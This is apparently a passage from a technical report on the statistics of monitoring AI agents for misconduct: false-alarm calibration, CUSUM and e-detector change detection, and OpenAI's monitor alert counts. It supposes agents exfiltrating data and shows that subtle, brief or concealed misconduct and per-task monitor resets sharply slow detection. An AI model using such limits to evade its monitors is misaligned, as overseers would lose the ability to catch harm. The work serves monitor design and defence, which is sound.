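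AWS does not state what distribution it assumes. Suppose the number of tokens per trajectory follows a normal distribution, the company knows its mean and standard deviation exactly, and only high values trigger alerts. Then 2.3% of harmless trajectories exceed the first threshold and 0.135% exceed the second. The company would get about 2,275 false warnings a day, 135 of them critical. Even if the harmful trajectory always triggered a critical alert, fewer than 1% of critical alerts would be real. Something like a short upload of customer data would be unlikely to trigger one.

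If token counts were normally distributed, a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean would give the required false alarm rate of nine in a million. But token counts probably have a longer tail than that, because a few tasks run far longer than the rest. If the logarithm of the count is normal instead, with a standard deviation of 1, about 1.8% of harmless trajectories would exceed a threshold of three standard deviations, giving 1,800 critical alerts a day instead of 135. Raising the threshold to 4.3 standard deviations would still leave about 840 a day. If the company doesn't know the shape of the distribution, it can be sure only that at most 10% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

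The same thresholds are reasonable for a few fleet-wide cost metrics. If the company checks a normally distributed total once an hour, the total would exceed its mean by three standard deviations about once a month by chance. The false alarms come from applying the threshold to 100,000 trajectories a day.

### Certifying a low false-alarm rate

If the company believes its monitor has a false-alarm rate of nine in a million, it needs a great deal of data to show that this is true. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum amount for a method that sets an alarm threshold from a calibration set, meaning labelled past examples. The paper is about detecting agents that will fail at their task, so its false alarms are alarms on successful trajectories, but the same mathematics applies to alarms on harmless ones.

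Let α be the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept. Some score is exceeded by exactly a share α of harmless trajectories, and the threshold must be at least that high. The company doesn't know that score, so it takes *n* harmless trajectories and records the highest score each one reached. The chance that a given trajectory stays below the required score is 1 − α, so the chance that all *n* do is (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that happens, even the highest score in the calibration set is too low to use as the threshold, and nothing in the data reveals it. To keep the chance of this at or below δ, the company needs

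$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and *n* is then roughly 3/α.

| False-alarm rate to certify | Harmless trajectories needed | False alarms this rate allows each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 9 in a million | about 333,000 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 0.1 |

The same limit applies in manufacturing. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) used 150 normal units for calibration, just enough to support a false-alarm rate of 2%. Even setting the alarm threshold at the highest score in the sample gave only 78% confidence that the rate was 1% or lower.

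Public benchmarks for agents are also too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* used 392 benign traces from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack. A detector that raised no false alarms on those traces would have shown only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.8%, which could still mean up to 760 false alarms a day in the 10,000-agent company.

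The minimum is also optimistic for a company testing a monitor whose threshold is already fixed. If the monitor's true false-alarm rate is exactly nine in a million, it has only a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 333,000 harmless trajectories. One false alarm raises the number required to about 527,000. To have a good chance of passing with 333,000, the monitor needs a true rate well below nine in a million.

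A confidence level of 95% also means that up to one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold that is too low, and in those cases the bound doesn't limit the number of false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate averaged over all possible calibration sets is guaranteed only to be at most α + δ, which is a very weak guarantee when δ is 5%. They therefore give nine-tenths of the allowed error to α and one-tenth to δ. Doing the same for a total of nine in a million would take about 1.7 million harmless trajectories. Their experiments needed only a few hundred calibration trajectories, but they allowed much higher false-alarm rates, such as 30% or 40%.

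The 10,000-agent company produces 333,000 trajectories in less than four days, so volume is not the main difficulty. The bound assumes that the trajectories are harmless, independent, and drawn from the same distribution as future work. Each of these conditions is hard to meet:

- Someone has to confirm that the trajectories are harmless. At three minutes each, reading 333,000 would take one reviewer about eight years. If nobody reads them, about three are probably harmful. These may have the highest scores, in which case a threshold based on the highest score would let similar harm through.
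- If 5,000 of the trajectories come from the same nightly job, they are nearly copies of one another and provide much less evidence than 5,000 different tasks.
- Four days of work may contain no quarterly accounts, no emergency repairs and no departing employee's passwords to replace.

### Extreme-value thresholds

When a company can't collect enough data to observe very rare scores, it can try to extrapolate from moderately rare ones using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems. Dutch engineers faced a similar problem after a 1953 storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. They had to choose a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, using records of mostly lower waves.

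Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, used it to set alarm thresholds. Their method starts from a theorem about the tails of distributions. Take a high cutoff *u* and look only at the scores *X* above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which these scores exceed *u* approximately follows one family of curves:

$$\Pr(X - u > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

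Here σ sets the scale of the tail and γ its shape. If γ is positive, the tail is long and very high scores are relatively common. If γ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if γ is negative, there is a highest possible score. The method estimates both numbers from the *k* scores above the cutoff, out of *n* scores in total. The threshold for a false-alarm rate of α is then

$$z = u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha n}{k}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right]$$

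Suppose the company has scores from *n* = 10,000 harmless trajectories. If it places the cutoff at the 98th percentile, as Siffer and colleagues do, *k* = 200 scores lie above it. For a false-alarm rate α of nine in a million, α*n*/*k* is 0.00045. The formula then gives a threshold 7.7σ above the cutoff if γ is 0 and 18.4σ above it if γ is 0.2.

This difference matters because an estimate of γ from 200 scores has a sampling error of about ±0.15. A company could easily estimate 0 when the true value was 0.1, and sometimes when it was 0.2. If the true value was 0.2 and the estimate of σ was correct, about 190 harmless trajectories in a million would exceed the threshold instead of nine, and the company would get 19 false alarms a day when it expected fewer than one. That is still better than 100, and the extrapolation needed only 10,000 trajectories instead of 333,000. But it only estimates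 the false-alarm rate and doesn't certify it.

Siffer and colleagues' streaming version, SPOT, begins with about 1,000 scores and updates the threshold as new ones arrive. If a score is above the threshold, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the score out of the model. If a score is between the cutoff and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the tail and re-estimates σ and γ. Lower scores only increase the count *n*.

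One test of SPOT used network traffic containing scans, which send large numbers of connection requests. SPOT monitored the share of connection requests in each 50-millisecond window, with α set to 1 in 10,000. It detected 86% of the malicious traffic and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the rest. The 4% is far above 1 in 10,000 partly because α applies to windows, while the 4% counts connections, and an alarm flagged every connection in its window, including the harmless ones.

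SPOT assumes that scores are independent and come from one distribution that does not change. A second version subtracts a moving average to allow for gradual change. Agent activity will often violate these assumptions. Suppose the 10,000 trajectories contain only routine coding, and one task in 50,000 is a company-wide password replacement with a very high anomaly score. That score comes from a different distribution, so the tail of the routine scores contains no information about it.

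The method also needs scores without a fixed maximum. If a judging model rates trajectories from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one in 500 harmless trajectories, no threshold can bring the false-alarm rate below 1 in 500 without ignoring every 10, which would mean raising no alarms.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

A reviewer may care less about the false-alarm rate than about precision, the share of alarms that are real. Statisticians call the expected share of alarms that are false the false discovery rate. If a method keeps this rate below 10%, expected precision is at least 90%. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, studied methods that control the rate on a stream without labelled examples of harm.

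These methods convert each anomaly score into a p-value, the probability that normal activity would score at least as high. An alarm goes off when the p-value of trajectory *t* is at or below a threshold *a<sub>t</sub>*, which changes over time. If the p-values are valid, a harmless trajectory triggers a false alarm with probability at most *a<sub>t</sub>*. The sum of all the thresholds so far is therefore an upper limit on the expected number of false alarms. A method called LORD keeps that sum below a chosen share of the number of alarms raised:

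$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_T}{\max(\text{alarms so far},\ 1)} \le 0.1$$

In effect, LORD has an error budget that every trajectory reduces and every alarm increases. If anomalies are common, alarms are frequent enough to replenish the budget and keep the thresholds usable.

If misconduct is rare, the budget runs out. The thresholds can add up to no more than 0.1 before the first alarm, so they would average at most one in a million if the 10,000-agent company's first 100,000 trajectories raised no alarms. They keep falling until there is an alarm. After a long period without one, no p-value is small enough to trigger an alarm, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. In simulations by Rebjock and colleagues, the detection rates of LORD and two similar methods fell towards zero as anomalies became rarer. Their precision seemed high only because they raised almost no alarms.

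Rebjock and colleagues solved this by giving old thresholds and old alarms less weight with each new observation, so the budget recovers and the thresholds never fall below a fixed minimum. In the simulations, this kept the detection rate up when anomalies were rare, but precision fell.

Precision can fall severely even when the method meets its formal guarantee. Rebjock and colleagues reduced the weight of past observations by 1% at each step. At 100,000 trajectories a day, an alarm would lose half its weight in about a minute. With a 10% target and the method's smoothing constant set to 1, the minimum threshold is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The company would get at least 100 false alarms a day for one harmful trajectory, so precision would be under 1%. The guarantee holds because it limits the expected share of recent alarms that are false at any given moment, and most of the time there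 are no recent alarms, so it doesn't ensure that 90% of a month's alarms are real.

Rebjock and colleagues found that their methods traded precision against detection much as a fixed threshold does, but the user can choose a target in advance without any labels. If the base rate is known, a fixed threshold is enough. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) gives a formula for that threshold. For a base rate of one in 100,000, the p-value threshold must be about one in 100,000 if half the alarms are to be real. Bayes' theorem gives the same false-alarm rate for a detector that misses nothing.

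All of these methods depend on accurate p-values, so calibration matters here too. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* found that control of the false discovery rate is very sensitive to the size of the calibration set. One reason is that a p-value usually comes from ranking a new score among *n* past ones, so it can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). To get a p-value as low as one in 100,000, the company needs about 100,000 scores from harmless behavior.

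The basic guarantee also requires independent p-values. Rebjock and colleagues extend the method to cases where each p-value depends on a limited number of recent ones, by delaying the threshold increase that follows an alarm. But if a server fails and thousands of agents retry their commands at once, each p-value could depend on many more earlier ones than the method allows for.

### What an absence of alarms shows

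When a monitor raises no alarm about a trajectory, the trajectory is almost certainly harmless, mainly because harmful trajectories are so rare. In the 10,000-agent company, 99.999% of all trajectories are harmless. Among trajectories without an alarm, the share rises to 99.9999% if the monitor detects 90% of harm, and stays at 99.999% if it detects nothing. Axelsson likewise pointed out that when an intrusion detector raises no alarm, an intrusion is very unlikely, whatever the detection rate.

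A long period without alarms can say something about the base rate. Each trajectory is harmful and detected with probability π*d*. If *n* independent trajectories produce no alarms, then with 95% confidence π*d* is at most about 3/*n*, and so

$$\pi \le \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

When a monitor raises no alarms, the upper limit on the rate of harmful trajectories is inversely proportional to the monitor's detection rate. After 10 million trajectories without an alarm, a monitor that detects 90% of harmful trajectories shows that fewer than about one in 3 million is harmful. A monitor that detects 1% shows only that the rate is below about one in 33,000. If the detection rate might be zero, the lack of alarms sets no upper limit.

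A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it should raise about 10,000 false alarms over 10 million harmless trajectories. If it raises none, the most likely explanation is that it has stopped receiving the logs.

OpenAI published real alert counts in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reviewed nearly all of the company's internal coding-agent activity, including the agents' reasoning. Over tens of millions of trajectories, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which were set off by deliberate tests, and no alerts of the highest severity.

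If there were 20 million trajectories in total, the monitor raised a moderate alert on one in 20,000, so its false-alarm rate at that level can't have been much above 0.005%. That would mean about five false alarms a day in the 10,000-agent company, compared with 100 in the earlier example. This is good evidence that a capable language model with access to an agent's reasoning can keep false alarms rare on real work. We can't calculate the monitor's precision without knowing how many of the 1,000 alerts were about real misconduct. We can't calculate the base rate from the alert count either, because many of the alerts came from tests and an unknown number of harmful trajectories may have raised no alert.

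The absence of highest-severity alerts is harder to interpret. With 95% confidence, it is compatible with up to about 3/*d* such trajectories in the whole record, however long the record is:

| Detection rate for the most severe misconduct | Number of such trajectories compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3 |
| 10% | about 30 |
| 1% | about 300 |

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, which is some evidence of a high detection rate. If there had been ten such reports, for example, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 74% of the kind of cases employees report. However, employees can only report misconduct they notice. A monitor could catch all of it and still miss misconduct that an agent concealed, which is the kind most likely to belong in the highest category.

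Measuring the detection rate for such cases requires examples of them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. Running more of these tests reduces sampling error, but that is usually a smaller problem than the difference between simulated and real misconduct. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 simulated attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%, and this uncertainty hardly changes the limit on the base rate. If real misconduct looks different from the simulations, the detection rate could be 1%, which would make the limit 90 times weaker.

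OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic. An audit can find harm that the monitor missed if the auditors read trajectories that raised no alarm. If they choose trajectories at random and recognise harm whenever they see it, the upper limit they can put on the rate of harm no longer depends on the monitor's detection rate. But reading 3,000 trajectories and finding no harm shows only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 and find none.

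## Detecting a change from evidence that builds up over time

When only one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful, a single suspicious action is weak evidence of misconduct. But a trajectory contains many actions, and a monitor that adds up the evidence from all of them can be far more accurate than one that judges each action alone. Statisticians study this kind of monitoring as sequential change detection. The monitor reads a stream of observations whose distribution may change at an unknown time, and it should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

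### Log-likelihood ratios

Suppose the monitor gives each action an anomaly score. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of scores while the agent behaves normally, and $f_1$ their distribution once it misbehaves. The log-likelihood ratio of a score *x* is

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

where the logarithm is natural. The ratio is positive if the score is more likely under misconduct and negative if it is more likely under normal behaviour. If the scores are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add up.

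For example, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the agent behaves properly, and that misconduct raises the mean to 1. Then ℓ(*x*) = *x* − 0.5. A score of 2 adds 1.5 to the total, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5.

This quantity is useful because it is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). Its average after the change is the KL divergence *D* between the two distributions, which measures how easy it is to tell their samples apart. For a shift of δ standard deviations, *D* is δ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation provides an average of 0.5 units of evidence per action.

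In the 10,000-agent company, the total must reach about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, for an alarm to be as likely real as false. At 0.5 per action, that takes about 23 actions. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds only 0.005 per action, so it would take about 2,300.

### Three rules for raising an alarm

Walter Shewhart, who developed control charts for factories in the 1920s and 1930s, used only the latest observation. In its modern form, the Shewhart chart raises an alarm when

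$$\ell(X_n) > b$$

where $X_n$ is the score of action *n* and *b* is a threshold.

The method E. S. Page published in 1954, now called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches *b*. The floor at zero keeps a long harmless record from hiding later misconduct. Without it, the total in the example would stand at about −500 after 1,000 normal actions, and it would take about 1,000 harmful actions to bring it back to zero. CUSUM in effect considers every possible starting time for the change and keeps the total for the one that gives the strongest evidence of misconduct.

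The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times instead of keeping only the largest:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(X_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts are cheap to run, because the monitor only has to store one number between actions.

The table applies them to ten invented scores from an agent that starts copying customer data at action 5.

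| Action | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 45.4 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 114 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 382 |

At action 3, CUSUM rises to 0.3, but the low score at action 4 would take it to −0.6, so it returns to zero. It climbs from action 5 onward, except for a small dip at action 8. If the threshold is 4, it raises an alarm at action 10.

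With that threshold, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 340 actions if the agent behaved normally. A Shiryaev-Roberts rule with the same false alarm rate has a threshold of about 190, so it also raises the alarm at action 10. A Shewhart chart with the same rate would raise an alarm only for a score above 2.75. No score in the table is higher than 2.1, so it would raise no alarm.

### Run length and delay

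The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold lengthens it. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), CUSUM with threshold $b$ has an average run length of at least $e^b$, so a threshold of log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. This guarantee is conservative, since a threshold of 4 guarantees only 55 actions, while the true figure in the example is about 340.

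Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. It depends on when the change happens and on the observations before it. If CUSUM is already at 3 because of a few odd but harmless actions, it will reach an alarm threshold of 4 sooner than if it were at zero.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case delay, the largest expected delay over all possible times of change and all possible observations before the change. For CUSUM, the expected delay is longest when the change happens while the total is at zero. Moshe Pollak later proposed a less pessimistic measure, which averages over the earlier observations and takes the worst case only over the time of change.

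Xie and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between run length and delay with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations after it occurred, but with a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky, since by a standard approximation, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 250 observations for a change this small, and about one false alarm every 1,000 observations.

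### The shortest possible delay

Lorden also proved how short the worst-case delay can be. For a long average run length γ, it is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

and CUSUM achieves it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe the argument. Start with a simple test that adds up the log-likelihood ratios from the first observation and raises an alarm if the total ever reaches log γ. If nothing is wrong, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/γ. If the agent is misbehaving, the total rises by *D* per observation on average, so it takes about log γ / *D* observations to get there.

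Since the time of the change is unknown, the next step is to start a new copy of the test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any copy does. This rule is the same as CUSUM. Lorden showed that its average run length is at least γ. If the change is present from the beginning, the rule detects it at least as fast as the first copy alone would. The harder part of the proof was to show that no other rule with the same average run length could do substantially better.

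Lorden's result holds in the limit of very long run lengths. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every run length. Other rules can still do better on average. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which CUSUM detected early changes faster than Shiryaev-Roberts but late changes more slowly.

The 10,000-agent company can use the formula to estimate how quickly a monitor could detect misconduct. Its agents take 10 million actions a day, so limiting false alarms to one a day requires an average run length of 10 million actions. The natural logarithm of 10 million is about 16.1. If misconduct shifts the score by one standard deviation, *D* is 0.5 and the delay is about 32 actions. If it shifts the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, *D* is 0.005 and the delay is about 3,200 actions. The formula is only a first approximation. A more exact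 calculation gives about 29 actions for the larger shift and about 2,000 for the smaller one, which is still far longer than a 100-action task.

Reducing false alarms adds relatively little detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, going from one false alarm a day to one every ten days adds only about five actions to the delay. The size of the shift matters much more, since halving it makes the delay four times as long. An agent that makes its misconduct look more like normal work can therefore greatly delay detection.

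### What resetting the monitor costs

Many monitors start over with each task. This makes sense if each task has its own normal behaviour, or if the cause of the misconduct ends with the task, as it may when an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page. But the monitor then has only 100 actions to collect evidence from.

Suppose the company allows one false alarm per 100,000 tasks, which is again one a day. The last column of the table shows the highest detection rate any rule could achieve by the end of a 100-action task, even if its designers knew that a harmful agent would misbehave from its first action.

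| Shift, in standard deviations | KL divergence | Approximate delay without resets | Highest detection rate within one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 actions | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32 actions | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 129 actions | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 516 actions | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3,224 actions | 0.05% |

Resetting barely affects detection of a large shift, but it makes a small one almost undetectable. It can also hide a large shift that starts late. If the agent misbehaves only in the last 20 actions and the shift is one standard deviation, no rule can detect it more than 58% of the time, even if the rule examines only those 20 actions.

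If the cause lies in the agent's memory or in the model, a monitor that carries its running total from one task to the next could detect even a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, so detection would take two or three days. By then the agent would have finished 20 to 30 tasks, which may be acceptable if its work is slightly careless but not if it is leaking data.

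A reset also returns the monitor to the point where it is slowest to detect a change. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation with CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts and two Bayesian rules, all set to an average run length of 1,000. For each rule, the delay was longest when the change came at the very start, because the statistic was then certain to be far from its threshold. Engineers sometimes give CUSUM a head start by setting its initial value above zero. This shortens the delay but causes more false alarms soon after each start, and a monitor that resets 100,000 times a day would be exposed to them constantly.

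### Dependent scores, unknown distributions and short changes

The delay formula assumes that observations are independent, that both distributions are known, and that the change lasts. Agent activity can violate all three assumptions.

An agent's actions depend on one another. An agent that opens one configuration file will probably open another, and a hard task may produce high scores for many actions in a row. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the company set its CUSUM threshold for an average run length of 10 million actions, assuming the scores were independent. By a standard approximation, the true average run length would be about 1,000 actions, and the company would get roughly 10,000 false alarms a day instead of one.

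In principle, the monitor can correct for dependence by comparing how likely each score is, given the earlier scores, if the agent is normal and if it is misbehaving. Xie and colleagues report that, under some conditions, a CUSUM built this way still has the shortest possible delay for long run lengths, with the long-run average evidence per observation replacing the KL divergence. But the company then has to know how scores depend on earlier ones for both normal and misbehaving agents.

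The company is unlikely to know the distribution of scores under misconduct. The CUSUM in the example is designed for a shift of one standard deviation and subtracts 0.5 from each score. If the real shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, the total still falls by 0.4 per action on average and keeps returning to zero. With the threshold set for a run length of 10 million actions, the average delay would be about 700,000 actions, compared with about 2,000 for a CUSUM designed for the smaller shift.

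One remedy is to consider many possible shifts at once and either use the one that fits the data best or take a weighted average over them. These methods usually have to keep old observations and recompute their totals, so in practice they use only a recent window of data.

There is also a statistical cost when the monitor uses many numbers per action. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit for a change that could affect *K* unknown quantities. In the worst case, the evidence needed rises from log γ to about

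$$\log \gamma + \frac{K}{2} \log \log \gamma$$

Dubey's monitor describes each step with 43 numbers. If misconduct could shift any of them by any amount, the evidence needed for a run length of 10 million would rise from 16 to about 76. The formula behind these figures leaves out a constant, so they are rough, but they suggest that adding features that carry little information about harm can slow detection.

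Misconduct may also be brief. Ten harmful actions with a shift of one standard deviation raise the CUSUM total by 5 on average, about a third of the way to an alarm, and the total then drifts back down. For brief changes, it makes more sense to maximise the chance of an alarm while the change lasts.

Halme and Koivunen describe a related rule for harm that grows quickly. If each further action of delay does β times as much harm as the one before, the best rule adds log β to the CUSUM total at every step, or about 0.1 per action for β = 1.1. The total rises faster, so the threshold has to be higher to keep the same run length, but the rule avoids the very long delays that would do the most harm.

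### A single irreversible act

If an agent can do all the damage with one upload, the monitor has to raise the alarm on that upload, because even a short delay is too late. Xie and colleagues credit Pollak and Krieger with proving that, among all rules with the same average run length, the Shewhart chart has the highest chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens.

The Shewhart chart performs best here because it ignores the past. If the observations are independent and everything before the upload came from normal behaviour, the earlier actions contain no information about whether the upload is harmful, and including them would only add noise. The best rule compares the upload's likelihood ratio with a threshold.

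The Shewhart chart can still perform poorly even where it is the best rule. With an average run length of 10 million, it can wrongly flag only one harmless action in 10 million, so its threshold has to be 5.2 standard deviations. If the harmful upload shifts the score by one standard deviation, the chart has about a one in 75,000 chance of catching it. To catch 90% of such uploads, the score would have to shift by about 6.5 standard deviations. The company would need a much better score, such as one from a judging model that reads what the agent is sending and to whom, or it could require approval for every upload to a new address.

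Real misconduct often includes preparation. An agent might search for credentials, collect files and compress them before it uploads anything. The change then begins well before the irreversible act, and a rule that accumulates evidence may catch it in time. A company can run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side, each with an average run length of 20 million, so that together they raise about one false alarm a day. For a shift of one standard deviation, running both adds less than two actions to CUSUM's delay.

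### E-processes and e-detectors

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. It resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the agent is misbehaving. The odds are set so that, if nothing is wrong, the gambler's expected wealth is at most one dollar whenever the gambler decides to stop.

If nothing is wrong, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 100,000 therefore has at most a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm over a whole trajectory, however long it is and however often the monitor checks.

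When both distributions are known, the product of the likelihood ratios is an e-process. But others need much less information. Suppose a judging model scores each action from 0 to 1, and the company knows only that a harmless agent's next score is at most 0.1 on average, whatever has happened before. The monitor can start at 1 and multiply by

$$1 + \lambda\,(X_n - 0.1)$$

after each action, where λ is the size of the bet and can be anything from 0 to 10. For a harmless agent, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the product is an e-process. With λ = 2, a score of 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 2.6 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.8. Thirteen scores of 0.9 in a row would take it past 100,000.

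This calculation works without independence or a known distribution, but the limit of 0.1 must hold for every kind of harmless work. If an agent replaces a former employee's passwords and the judging model scores most of its actions at 0.6, the evidence will grow and the guarantee won't apply.

An e-process tests whether something has been wrong from the start. To detect a change at an unknown time, *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) starts a new e-process at every observation. Adding up the e-processes gives a version of Shiryaev-Roberts, and keeping the largest gives a version of CUSUM. The paper calls either result an e-detector. If nothing is wrong, an e-detector's expected value when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of observations by then, so an alarm threshold of *b* guarantees an average run length of at least *b*.

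Shin and colleagues tried this on eight seasons of winning and losing margins for the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. The detector assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or worse before any improvement, so nobody had to specify how the margins were distributed or how much they varied. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

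*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) examines how general these methods are. Any rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm is equivalent to setting a threshold on some e-process. The relationship is more complicated for e-detectors, because a long average run length is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

For example, a useless rule could raise an alarm on the first action with 1% probability, and otherwise wait until action 11 million. Its average run length would be more than 10 million actions. But if the company restarted the rule for every task, it would get 1,000 false alarms a day and never detect anything.

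An e-detector can't behave like this. Ramdas shows that if nothing is wrong, an e-detector with threshold *b* has at most a *t*/*b* chance of raising an alarm within the first *t* observations. With a threshold of 10 million, the chance of a false alarm in a 100-action task is at most one in 100,000, so the company can reset the monitor for every task and still expect at most one false alarm a day. A similar limit holds when the stopping time depends on the data, such as when monitoring ends because the agent has finished. Conversely, every rule that satisfies this stronger condition is equivalent to setting a threshold on some e-detector.

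A company that wants this protection therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors. But the theorem doesn't help it find a good e-detector. The one that Ramdas constructs for a given rule stays at zero until the rule raises its alarm and then jumps to *b*, so the company must already have the rule. Ramdas also defines a weaker kind of e-detector that covers every rule with a long average run length, including the useless one above.

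The basketball example still required a description of normal performance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement too. Its detector raises an alarm only if the evidence for a change is strong against every possible baseline. Under suitable conditions, its delay is still about log γ / *D* for long run lengths. One of the paper's examples detects a change in how often a system moves between two states, which is a simple version of monitoring how often one tool call follows another.

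The drawback of this generality is that the change has to come late enough for the detector to learn what was normal before it. If an agent misbehaves from its first action, the detector can't distinguish it from an agent for which such behaviour is normal. Resetting the detector at each task would therefore be particularly damaging, since it would have to relearn the baseline within 100 actions. Saha and Ramdas also show that controlling the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, instead of the average run length, adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

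Similar methods can test whether normal behaviour itself has drifted.

### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues applied e-processes to AI agents in E-valuator, which they released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. A verifier, such as a judging model, gives a score after each step, and E-valuator uses these scores to stop trajectories that are going to fail.

Sadhuka and colleagues do not assume that scores are independent. They compare the whole sequence of scores so far with the sequences from failed and successful trajectories:

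$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

This ratio is an e-process, and on failing trajectories its logarithm grows at least as fast on average as that of any other. Nobody knows the two distributions, so E-valuator estimates the ratio. For each step, it trains a simple classifier on labelled trajectories to predict success from the scores so far. If *g* is the predicted chance of success and π is the overall share of trajectories that succeed, then

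$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g}{g} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose that 80% of trajectories succeed, but after five steps the classifier gives this one only a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 1/4 to 4, so the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, Ville's inequality would require a ratio of 20 before stopping the agent, so it could continue.

Ville's inequality applies only if the ratio is exact. An estimated ratio can break the guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold from a calibration set instead.

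Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on three agents and six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, when the allowed false-alarm rate is 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
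| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator had the highest detection rate of the methods that stayed within the limit, as it did on the other datasets. It also detected failures faster. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it took an average of 5.5 steps to reject a failing trajectory when the limit was 30%, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

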